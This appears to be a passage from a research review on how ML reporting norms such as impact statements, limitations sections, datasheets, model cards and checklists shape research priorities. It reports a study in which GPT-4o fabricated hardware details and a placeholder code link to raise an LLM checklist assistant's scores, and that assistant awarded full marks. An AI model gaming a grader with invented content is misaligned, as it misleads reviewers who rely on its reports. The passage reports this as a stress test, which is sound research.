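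Some laws also require results broken down by group, although they apply to products and not to conference papers. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the EU's AI Act requires the documentation for a high-risk system to cover its performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. New York City has detailed rules for bias audits of automated hiring tools. Barr and colleagues complain that the AI Act never defines bias or fairness, which leaves developers to choose among measures that can conflict. A conference that required fairness results would face the same problem, and authors might pick whichever measure made their model look best.

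### The case for statements as education

Many organizers would say that the number of rejections is a poor measure of ethics review. Bengio and colleagues described their ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive," and assigned reviewers even to papers with little chance of acceptance so that everyone whose paper was flagged could learn something. NAACL's ethics chairs did the same, hoping that authors would remember the questions when planning their next project, even if it was too late to change the current one.

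Some evidence supports this. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors used the 2020 statement to investigate ethical problems thoroughly. The pool of ethics reviewers at NeurIPS also grew about sixfold, from 105 people in 2021 to 641 in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025), while submissions rose only about 2.4 times. Many of these reviewers were probably experts already, so the growth doesn't prove that the conference trained them. But the conference gave them a regular role in reviewing, and hundreds of authors now get advice from someone who knows the subject.

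The conference rules may also have influenced decisions about which projects to start. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford launched their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. A review before a project begins can change the data, the goal or the decision to go ahead. These reviews are probably the best argument that the conference rules did more than the statements suggest. However, this account comes from the people who ran the NeurIPS process, and the three institutions had other reasons to worry about ethics in 2020 and 2021.

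Most authors surveyed in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement. Two hours is about 0.1% of the work on a project that takes 200 eight-hour days. That is enough time to write down concerns they already had, but not to run a serious fairness test.

The rule was also new, so many authors must have started their projects before they heard of it. NAACL published its ethics guidance only a month before the submission deadline, and its chairs acknowledged that an ethics section cannot repair a study whose data collection violated people's privacy. These first statements were bound to come late in the work, so they are a poor test of what a permanent requirement might do. NeurIPS removed the separate statement just as researchers who already knew about it were starting new projects.

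ICML has required its statement for long enough to allow a better test. Researchers could follow authors who submitted there several times and check whether their later papers used different data, included results by group or tackled different problems. The comparison group would need to be authors who started in the same year and on the same topics but mostly published elsewhere. If writing the statements educates authors, the two groups' methods and results should differ, including in papers for conferences that don't require a statement.

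## What reviewers and citations reward

Authors still need accepted papers and citations to build a career, whatever they learn from writing an impact statement. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can check what its reviewers care about.

### What reviewers criticize

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 into ten categories. They then built a statistical model to predict each reviewer's initial score from these categories and the length of the comments. Categories with larger weights in the model did more to predict the score.

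| Subject of the comment | Weight as a weakness | Weight as a strength |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Methodology | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Motivation | 0.20 | – |
| Writing | – | 0.23 |
| Results | – | 0.19 |

A dash means that the weight was not among the eleven largest. Two of those eleven were for the length of the comments. Reviewers' most frequent complaints about experiments were weak or missing baselines (the competing methods in a comparison), too few datasets, missing tests of a method's individual parts, and poor reproducibility. So reviewers do criticize papers for lacking at least one property that the reporting norms promoted.

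One of the ten categories covered ethics and broader impact, including complaints that authors had ignored bias, fairness or safety. It did not rank in the top eleven as either a strength or a weakness. Reviewers may rarely raise these subjects, or may raise them without changing their scores. The weights don't show which explanation is right, because researchers usually rescale each category by how much it varies, which shrinks the weight of rare complaints. A complaint in 1% of reviews would need to change scores about five times as much as a complaint in half of them to get the same weight.

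The "results" category, which included complaints about small gains, was also not among the top eleven weaknesses. That only partly supports Karl and colleagues' view that reviewers use performance as a stand-in for a paper's worth. But they also argue that researchers quickly abandon methods that fail to beat the best existing score, so reviewers would never see papers about those methods.

None of these weights is strong evidence, because the full model had an average F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for a model that used only comment length.

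The review form may matter as much as reviewers' tastes. ICLR reviewers give each paper an overall rating and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. The contribution score correlated most strongly with the overall rating. The form has no separate score for calibration, so a reviewer impressed by a low calibration error must decide whether it counts as a contribution.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) examined the weaknesses that human and AI reviewers found in 300 ICLR 2026 papers. It grouped the weaknesses by similarity instead of using categories chosen in advance. The 14 themes included statistical rigor, computing costs and robustness to attacks, but not fairness, ethics or calibration. The method assigned every comment to a theme, so it could have put a few comments about fairness in a larger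 theme.

Human reviewers raised concerns about how much computing a method needs more often than the AI reviewers did, and asked for baselines less often. If reviewers use AI to write more of their reviews, authors may have even more reason to spend their time on performance comparisons. The human reviewers' concern about computing rewards efficiency in a way, but a reviewer who says a method needs too much computing is probably thinking about whether people can use it, not about its emissions.

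These demands are less universal than authors sometimes suggest. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counts stock criticisms, such as requests for comparisons with more recent work or remarks about computational cost, in 192 human reviews from ICLR. None appeared more than 14 times (about 7% of reviews). The count covers only generic wording, so requests for a named baseline could be much more common. ICLR reviewers also fill in an ethics field, but they can answer "No ethics review needed" in a few seconds.

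### Reviewers' shortcuts

Reviewers with several papers to assess and little time often rely on simple rules, such as dismissing a result as unsurprising or a method as too simple. Anna Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein described many of these rules in 2020, and ACL Rolling Review later warned its reviewers against 14 of them, which it called "lazy thinking." At ACL 2023, lazy thinking made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews.

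Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, had experts label 500 passages from the "weaknesses" sections of reviews from 2022. The most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without explaining why the paper needed them, followed by unsupported complaints about novelty and then complaints about language errors. GPT-4 had first picked out passages that looked suspicious, so the results show which shortcuts were most common but not what share of all reviews contained one.

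The labels also don't record which experiments the reviewers wanted. A reviewer might have asked for a robustness test or a fourth accuracy benchmark. Authors have reason to comply with either request, because refusing could get the paper rejected. If most requests are for more accuracy results, reviewers are adding to the reward for accuracy without meaning to.

EMNLP's 2020 guidelines warned reviewers about two other habits: placing less value on papers that contribute a dataset, and rejecting work because it doesn't use a fashionable approach. The ACL Rolling Review list left both out, and Purkayastha and colleagues restored them. The first habit could help explain why NLP submissions with new data were accepted at a lower rate in 2020 and 2021.

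Warning reviewers about shortcuts may not be enough if the warnings are vague. Two experienced annotators using the original guidelines agreed only weakly on which shortcut a passage contained (a kappa of 0.31). With clearer definitions and examples, their kappa on a new set of passages rose to 0.52. In a separate experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues had reviewers rewrite reviews with or without feedback on lazy thinking, and judges found the reviews rewritten with feedback more thorough and easier to act on.

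### Does admitting a weakness cost authors?

Limitations sections only work if authors can be honest in them without having their papers rejected. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reproduces reviewer instructions that refer to the NeurIPS ethics guidelines and state that "authors should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible social harm.

Many authors don't seem to trust reviewers to treat disclosed limitations fairly. *REAL ML* (2022), which developed a tool to help researchers describe limitations, interviewed 26 people and surveyed four more. Over half of the participants mentioned a fear that disclosure would make rejection more likely. One researcher disclosed only a few known limitations to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper." Another left out possible harm to society because other machine learning papers didn't mention it. Most interviewees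 volunteered through social media, so they may have worried about limitations more than the average researcher does.

A third researcher tested several stopping rules and kept one that lowered accuracy but made the method as efficient as possible. This is a rare direct example of someone using a second property, efficiency, to make a choice. The researcher gave it as an example of a limitation, which suggests that authors have a reason not to trade accuracy for something else, since they may then have to admit the lower accuracy to reviewers.

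A compulsory limitations section could reduce the disadvantage of admitting weaknesses. If only a few authors admit them, their papers may look worse than competing ones. If everyone has to, reviewers might lower every score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking of papers unchanged. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examined the limitations sections of 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had a dedicated section when sections were voluntary. The share reached 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, the first of these conferences to require one, and 100% at EMNLP 2025.

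Authors still decide which limitations to mention, and some are safer to admit than others. The share of limitations sections that mentioned limited scope rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing type of scope limitation concerned model size, and authors typically warned that their findings might not apply to larger models. Reviewers are unlikely to reject a paper because its authors couldn't afford to test the largest model. But the admission is often true, and the arrival of very large models could explain much of the increase.

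Authors also tend to soften their admissions. Thaeprasit and colleagues looked at what came immediately before and after each limitation, and compared this with what they would expect if authors had put their statements in random order:

| Where authors wrote something other than a limitation | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Future work, straight after a limitation | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| Strong results, straight before a limitation | 17.5% | 11.8% |

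The share for strong results rose to 23.3% before an admission that the method performed poorly. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section with no explicit limitation. Some of these authors wrote only that they would like to extend the work to other settings, so readers had to infer that they hadn't tested those settings.

Authors who feared a penalty would write this way, but that doesn't prove the penalty exists. The sample contains only accepted papers, whose authors evidently hadn't admitted enough limitations to be rejected. A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give half the reviewers a paper that states one additional, genuine limitation and the other half the same paper without it, then compare the scores.

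The answer may be different for AI reviewers. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) reports that AI-written reviews were 4.5 times as consistent with authors' stated limitations as human reviews, so an AI reviewer may repeat the limitations an honest author discloses as criticisms. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites earlier evidence that AI reviewers are biased against authors who disclose limitations honestly. A repeated criticism does not always lower the score, but authors who expect an AI reviewer have another reason to choose harmless limitations to disclose.

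### How carefully reviewers reason

Reviewers have to read closely to reward an honest disclosure or notice a weak fairness test. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to rate how well reviewers justified their judgments, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for ICLR reviews fell from 3.03 in both 2021 and 2022 to 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. Over the same period, the share of reviews that seemed to rely mainly on impressions rose from 11% to 35%.

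Shorter reviews probably don't explain all of the decline, because a gap of 0.21 points between 2021 and 2025 remained after adjustment for length. But the 2025 reviews all came from accepted papers, while those from earlier years came from randomly chosen papers. This difference could account for some of the drop after 2023, though not the drop between 2022 and 2023.

The ratings are also uncertain. The Claude model had no access to the papers, so it could not check whether a detailed criticism was correct. An earlier version of Claude, run on a subset of the reviews, gave the same overall label only 33% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the trend descriptive and list several possible causes, including ICLR's growth, changes in its policies and reviewers' use of AI.

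If the decline is real, it weakens rules that rely on reviewers' judgment, such as AAAI's instruction to assess reproducibility from the submitted materials. A reviewer who rejects a method as "incremental" on a first impression probably won't open the code or ask whether a fairness table covers the right groups. Conferences may need to give these checks to people with fewer papers to read, as they already do with ethics reviews.

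### Do reproducible papers get more citations?

Citations are a second reward, and they don't depend on a few overworked reviewers. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) compared citation rates for the 255 papers he had previously tried to reproduce. The reproducible papers had higher citation rates than the others, as did papers with released code compared with those without it.

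Raff modeled the number of citations a paper received each year instead of using one total. In a simplified form, the model is:

log(expected citations) = b + β × reproduced

Here "reproduced" is 1 if the reproduction succeeded and 0 if it failed. A β of 0.2, for example, would mean that reproducible papers get about 22% more citations, because e^0.2 is about 1.22. The full model also allows for papers that take years to attract attention or that people soon forget.

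The result contradicted a 2021 finding by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy that studies in psychology, economics and social science received more citations if other researchers had failed to replicate them. Raff reanalyzed their data and found no clear relationship between replication and citations in any of the three fields. When he combined the fields in a simpler model, the answer depended on whether the citation counts came from Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, which is a good reason not to trust the combined result.

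Raff's machine learning result is encouraging, but he chose many of the papers because they interested him, and he counted a paper as a failure if one person couldn't reproduce it. He published the reproduction attempts in 2019, so the papers also can't show whether the conference forms made reproducibility more rewarding.

Citation counts vary so much that small samples can easily mislead. In the data from the other fields, the average was 438 citations and the standard deviation about 710. A study comparing averages in such data would need around 4,100 papers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Raff's model handles uneven counts better, but with a sample of 255 it can reliably detect only large effects, and it will tend to overestimate the effects it detects.

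Other evidence is weaker. One respondent to the journal survey in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reported 15% more citations after one year and 33% more after two, apparently for reproducible articles. There was no comparison group, so the increase could have many causes. When asked how to reward authors, 46.2% of respondents preferred a reproducibility badge, which journals can give without waiting for citations.

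### Strong groups can create a false reward

Researchers at well-funded laboratories may have engineers to prepare code, more time to write and a large audience for anything they publish. They would then share more code and receive more citations even if sharing had no effect. Suppose strong groups and other groups each publish 100 papers:

| | Papers with code | Papers without code | Citations per paper, with or without code |
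|---|---|---|---|
| Strong groups | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Other groups | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Average citations across both groups | 39 | 19 | |

Papers with code have twice as many citations overall as papers without it, but within each research group, the two are cited equally often. A researcher would therefore not double their citations by releasing code.

*Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) found that ratings of about 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 also rose with the authors' reputation, even for submissions classed as blind, perhaps because well-known groups wrote better papers. Ratings rose more steeply with reputation when an earlier preprint had made the authors identifiable, which suggests that some reviewers were also influenced by names. The researchers treat this comparison as descriptive because the identifiable authors came from more prestigious institutions.

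Clear writing could be another confounder, since careful authors may both explain and document their work well. Rangarajan and Krishnan compared the abstracts of the most cited tenth of NeurIPS papers with those of the least cited tenth. Sentences in the most cited group were 1.24 words shorter, and the abstracts scored 2.1 points higher on a 100-point readability scale. These differences are too small to explain much on their own.

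Matching is the simplest remedy. A researcher would pair each paper that shared code with one that did not, choosing papers from the same year and topic whose authors had similar standing. This would remove the false reward in the example above, but it would not account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how careful the authors were.

Comparing papers by the same group controls for more of these hidden differences, because the group's reputation and resources stay roughly constant. However, a group may release code only for its best work, or only after a paper becomes popular and readers ask for the code. Code release dates would help rule out the second possibility.

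A new conference rule can help estimate how sharing code affects citations, because it makes some authors share code who otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a rule raises the share of papers with code from 40% to 70%, and citations rise 3% more than at a similar conference without the rule. If the rule affected citations only through code, the gain for each additional paper that shared code would be about 10% (3% divided by 0.30). NeurIPS's 2019 code policy is a poor case for this method because the conference introduced its checklist at the same time. The method would also need tens of thousands of papers to detect a 3% rise in average citations if citations were as uneven as those in Raff's data from other fields.

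### Citing a norm without following it

The researchers who proposed model cards and datasheets have been rewarded with more than 2,000 citations for each proposal. But authors cite *Datasheets for Datasets* for different reasons. Some, such as Jiang and colleagues, write a datasheet for their own data. Others study documentation, and still others mention datasheets in one sentence about responsible AI and then release a dataset without one.

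To find out how often papers that cite datasheets also use them, someone would have to read a sample of those papers and check what data the researchers released. If 60 of 200 papers came with a new dataset and 15 of those datasets had a datasheet, the rate of use would be 25%, because the other 140 papers had no new dataset to document. Reading the datasheets would then show whether the researchers had answered the questions or only copied the headings.

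Citations to datasets and benchmarks are just as ambiguous. A benchmark can collect more citations than most methods because everyone who tests a model on it cites it. The paper that introduced SuperGLUE was among the most cited at NeurIPS, but researchers mostly cite it because it is a widely used test of performance. A lab that cites HELM for its accuracy ranking adds to HELM's citation count even if nobody at the lab has looked at the calibration scores.

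## Experiments and surveys on documentation

Unlike citation counts and review scores, an experiment can show what an author would have done without a datasheet or a checklist, because researchers give the document to some people and withhold it from others. But the experiments on documentation are mostly small, and they tend to measure whether people noticed something or wrote something down.

### Do engineers notice more with a datasheet?

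Karen Boyd tested the effect of datasheets in a 2021 study. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) calls it a notable exception in a little-studied area. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers, some of them students, to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewelry stores that wanted to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Everyone got 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that about 70% showed men and nearly 90% showed white people. Eleven participants, picked at random, also got a datasheet. All the participants worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud.

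Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem while working, compared with four of the 12 without one. In groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 22% of the time. The recordings are better evidence than the totals, because four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. Some were reacting to technical facts, such as how the photographs had been selected, rather than to a warning about ethics.

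One engineer joked through most of the datasheet, then reached the answer that nobody had analyzed the effects on the people in the photographs, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". This suggests that it can be useful to document that an analysis was not done.

It is less clear whether the engineers would have acted on what they noticed, because the study ended with a plan and nobody trained a model. The four participants who considered finding a different dataset all had a datasheet. This is the most promising result, since new training data would change the model itself. But it is one of many patterns that could have turned up in the interviews, and an engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

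Boyd eventually asked the engineers about ethics directly, and by the end of the interviews 22 of the 23 had named a problem. Most of them already knew enough to see one, so a colleague who asked about ethics might do as much good as a datasheet. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias and policing were on many people's minds. Boyd's datasheet acknowledged the skewed demographics, whereas the typical dataset card on Hugging Face has very little about bias.

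### Prompts for people writing model cards

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) studied writers of documentation rather than readers. They built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and flags empty sections before the user exports the card.

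They recruited 16 people who had shared at least one model and randomly gave half of them the tool. Each participant did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first task, participants chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from different features of the data and updated the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations to the card, and none of the eight without it did. A difference this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. Because of a technical fault, one of the three could not use DocML until the end of the second task, so it may not have prompted that person's addition.

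The DocML tool didn't help people find mistakes. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the original card and the code, which gave each group 24 chances to correct one. The group with the tool corrected nine, and the group without it corrected ten.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lab study is a poor test of nudging, because they had just told both groups about model cards. They would have preferred to watch developers at work over a long period, but too few people used model cards to make that feasible.

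Two of the participants who wrote about ethics disclosed that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, but changing the work would have meant removing those inputs and retraining the model. The experiment could also have shown whether the tool affected which of the two models people chose, and why, but its research questions were all about documentation.

### Do better cards attract users?

*What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment on Hugging Face. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged nearly 600 words. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards, and randomly picked 92 similar models as a comparison group.

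The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They divided each model's downloads by its average before the uploads, to stop a few very popular models from dominating the results. They then subtracted the comparison group's change from the change for the models with new cards.

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
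|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The later batch did significantly better than its comparison group (p = 0.01), but the earlier, larger batch showed no effect. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the earlier batch. That explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison groups should already account for any holiday effect.

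Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models. Weighting the two batches by the precision of their estimates reduces the rise to about 3%. A modest benefit is plausible, but a developer shouldn't count on a 29% increase.

Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about what developers try to improve. The developers didn't write these cards, so the experiment couldn't test whether writing one makes a developer think. The models also stayed the same. A card can attract users by including an example of how to run the model, and a card that reveals a serious flaw should arguably reduce downloads.

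### An AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant that NeurIPS 2024 authors could use to check their 15 checklist answers against their paper. The assistant gave written advice on each answer and marked it as fine or in need of improvement. Reviewers never saw the results. Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 different papers.

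There was no control group. The organizers invited volunteers only eight days before the abstract deadline, so few authors could have had time to run a new experiment, even if the advice was good.

Among the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70% said the feedback would lead them to modify their paper. When Goldberg and colleagues asked what they would change, 35 responses described a specific change. The most common, in 14 responses, was a fuller justification on the checklist itself. Six included plans to add more detail about experiments, data or computing, and at most two mentioned standard errors.

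The resubmissions are better evidence than the authors' promises. Authors ran 40 papers through the assistant a second time, and for 39 of them they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. For 22 papers, authors had changed an answer, usually only one. Three switched from "no" to "yes" on error bars, which could mean that they ran or reported extra analyses. But Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, not the papers, so those authors may just have reread the question.

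The assistant also found fault with between eight and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission, which probably didn't help authors tell serious omissions from trivial ones. Of the 52 responses that described problems with the assistant, 20 complained that it was inaccurate and 14 that it was too strict. It asked one author for more experimental details about a thought experiment.

Raising the assistant's scores was much easier with false information. Goldberg and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite authors' justifications over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback but leaving the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware for one answer and gave a placeholder web address as the code repository for another. The assistant, which did not open links, gave both answers full marks.

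This was a simulated attack, and real authors had nothing to gain from a high score. If a conference used such a tool to screen papers, authors would benefit from scoring high, and Goodhart's law would apply.

Human checkers struggle with these forms too. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an earlier test of whether GPT-4 could verify NeurIPS checklists, used an answer key prepared by a computer science student who had published at the conference. Where the student was less familiar with the details, the key used the answer given by the checked paper's authors, so it relied partly on the answers it was meant to check.

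### When software fills in the form

An AI system can write a convincing justification that no researcher has thought about. In a milder version already in use, Hugging Face's card-writing tool supplies ready-made text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on what popular cards say about the same type of model (*User Studies*, 2022). Hugging Face reports that this led people to create more cards, and hopes that it encourages experienced writers to add more text of their own.

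The ready-made text may well be true of most models of that type, but developers can accept a paragraph with one click, which leaves little room for the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted. How much is lost depends on the question. A developer who has to work out who might misuse a model could decide to build it differently, but would learn little from typing in a batch size by hand.

A machine-written card could still help readers, as the employee's cards may have done for some of the 42 models. An AI system might also help developers if it ran the tests for each group of users instead of only describing the risks. The developers would not have reflected beforehand, but they would find a measured gap between groups harder to ignore than an open question about fairness.

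Researchers could test whether automation reduces reflection by giving half of a group of developers a blank risks section and the other half a pre-filled one, then counting the real weaknesses each half identified. They would have to count only weaknesses specific to the model, because the pre-filled group would otherwise start with an advantage.

### What people say about the forms

Hugging Face also asked eight people to rank the sections of a model card. They found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest to write, though the risks section was also the second one they looked at when reading a card. Only two of the eight were machine learning engineers, and the others included a lawyer and an executive assistant, so this is weak evidence of what people find difficult. It is consistent with the audits, in which developers often left the limitations section empty, and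 suggests that they did so partly because the section is hard to write.

In the summer of 2020, Heger and colleagues watched 14 practitioners at a large technology company try to fill in a datasheet, a 15-page document with all 51 questions, and interviewed them before and afterward. The participants thought documentation was useful, but mainly for finding data and helping new colleagues. They cared more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should use it and what could go wrong. Although many questions concerned fairness, privacy and consent, the participants did not connect the datasheet with responsible AI.

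This result suggests that the questions alone may not make dataset creators reflect, but Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as an evaluation of datasheets. They left out the guidance on when to answer each question, and most participants chose internal datasets that nobody outside the company would see. They recommend telling people more directly how a feature of the data could cause harm.

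The participants also wanted software to fill in as much as possible, and several thought the code was the best documentation anyway. Heger and colleagues did not simply adopt this request, because automation conflicts with the aim of prompting reflection.

Academic researchers seem to have a similar gap between what they believe and what they do. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of them in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. They thought about consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

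Several regarded impact statements as superficial. One said the statements make researchers think about society when writing, rather than "when they are designing studies". Another doubted that most reviewers would seriously consider the statement when deciding on a paper. Some had assumed that a university ethics board would catch any problems, but American rules require these boards to consider a study's participants, not its wider effects on society.

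However, 13 of the researchers described unintended consequences that affected their later decisions. Three dropped a project or an idea, and three found a new research direction. One changed topics after reading Reddit comments about the work, and another's adviser turned down an idea because of its possible harmful uses.

These are real changes in what people chose to study, which the experiments on documentation did not measure. In the examples, a user, a critic or a supervisor prompted the change, not a form. Only 20 people were interviewed, all doing applied research, so it is unclear how common such changes are. The examples do suggest that the forms would have more effect if they brought a critic into the project early. Some interviewees wanted a checklist for this purpose, provided that it helped them think of consequences and showed when to bring in an expert.

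### What researchers value and what they think others value

Researchers' decisions also depend on what they expect colleagues to appreciate, and those expectations can be wrong. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked 327 active NLP authors whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many others they thought would agree. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than the average prediction. Respondents also thought that the field focused too much on benchmark scores, and they overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks.

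The survey suggests many respondents also doubt whether citations reflect value. Most (82%) expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, yet 74% said private companies had too much influence on the field.

Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid an important topic because they believe reviewers won't value it. In the divided-effort model, people act on the reward they expect, which may be lower than the real one. If half of reviewers would welcome a paper on calibration but researchers believe only a fifth would, they will do too little of that work. Reporting norms could then help by making a shared preference visible, without changing anyone's values.

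Still, researchers might not stop chasing benchmarks even if they knew their colleagues would approve. People can dislike benchmark-chasing in an anonymous survey and still demand another baseline when they review a paper, as ICLR reviewers often do. The respondents were only about 5% of active NLP authors, Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, where critics of the field may be especially vocal. The survey also asked what colleagues believed, not what reviewers rewarded. A more direct survey would ask authors how much they value fairness, calibration and efficiency, how much they think reviewers reward each one, and how they scored the last few papers they reviewed.

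### The missing experiment

The experiments on documentation mostly stop one step before the point at which someone would have to change a model or a project.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What would show a change in priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's datasheet | Ethical problems that engineers mentioned | Engineers replace the data or refuse the project |
| Bhat and colleagues' card tool | Edits to a model card | People choose a different model because of the card |
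| *What's documented in AI?* | Downloads | Developers improve a weakness that the card revealed |
| Goldberg and colleagues' assistant | Checklist answers and planned revisions | Authors run new tests and act on the results |

A better experiment would begin before anyone had trained a model. Researchers could recruit research groups at the start of a project and randomly assign each to one of four conditions:

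| | Usual reviewing | Reviewers also score calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No form | Ordinary practice | Reward alone |
| Calibration form at the start and end | Reporting alone | Reporting and reward |

The divided-effort model predicts a clear change only where reviewers score calibration. If reflection matters as much as the inventors of datasheets hoped, filling out the form should have an effect even without a reward.

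The main outcome should come from the groups' training records, not from their papers. An independent evaluator could look at every version of a model that a group trained and count how often the group kept one that was slightly less accurate but better calibrated. The evaluator could also measure calibration on new data, in case anyone had gamed the published test. Two years later, the researchers could check whether more of the groups had started projects on calibration.

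Suppose that 5% of groups normally let calibration influence their choice of model, and the form doubles that to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 groups with the form and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NeurIPS has more than enough authors, but persuading them to share their training records would be hard. The researchers would also have to assign whole groups to a condition, because colleagues would talk about the form.

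A conference could run a less demanding version by announcing an extra checklist question to a random half of research groups several months before the deadline. It might ask which measurements they used to choose their final model. NeurIPS authors already justify every checklist answer, so this would add very little writing. But on the NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), "NA" covers both "not applicable" and "not available". The new question would have to separate the two, or authors who had no choice to make would look the same as authors who kept no record of their choice.

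The quickest version of the experiment would take only an afternoon, with a setup like the one Bhat and colleagues used. Each participant would choose which of two models to release, one slightly more accurate and the other much better calibrated. Everyone would see both scores for each model, but only half would have to write a model card covering calibration before choosing.

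## Efficiency, energy and safety: properties with other forces behind them

Without such an experiment, the next best approach is to examine why researchers improved the properties they clearly did improve. If reporting norms were the main cause, the properties with the strongest norms should have improved most. The most useful comparison is between the cost of running a model and its carbon emissions, which both depend largely on how much computing the model needs. Customers pay the running cost but rarely ask about emissions.

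### Cheaper models

Efficiency was a minority interest when the conference forms were new. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) examined 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR and recorded the main contribution claimed in each. A paper could be counted under both accuracy and efficiency.

| Main contribution | ACL | NeurIPS | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Efficiency | 10% | 55% | 20% |

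The NeurIPS figure is high because many of the NeurIPS papers contain proofs of how quickly an algorithm converges, which is a theoretical kind of efficiency. The sample is also very small. If each conference supplied 20 papers, ACL's 10% is two papers.

Schwartz and colleagues described the cost of a result as the product of three things:

cost ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments a team runs to tune its settings. Halving E halves the total computation, but a team that then runs three times as many experiments uses 50% more than before. Most efficiency research reduced only E, so that models could run on phones or in self-driving cars. Schwartz and colleagues observed that such work was "generally not motivated by being green".

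Three techniques have since become common. Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision, distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and sparse models use only part of their network for each word. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the more than two million models on Hugging Face are quantized copies or other conversions of existing models. Prices show that the work had results, but a yearly count of papers on these techniques would be better evidence of what researchers pursue.

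*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark scores with old price lists to estimate what it cost to reach a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The research group Epoch AI found that the price per token (a word or part of one) fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The paper's estimates are lower partly because they account for the number of tokens each model used. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so an answer can be expensive even if each token is cheap.

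*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or about 2.9-fold a year. That looks slow beside the other estimates, but Du's figure doesn't adjust for the fact that models were far better in 2026.

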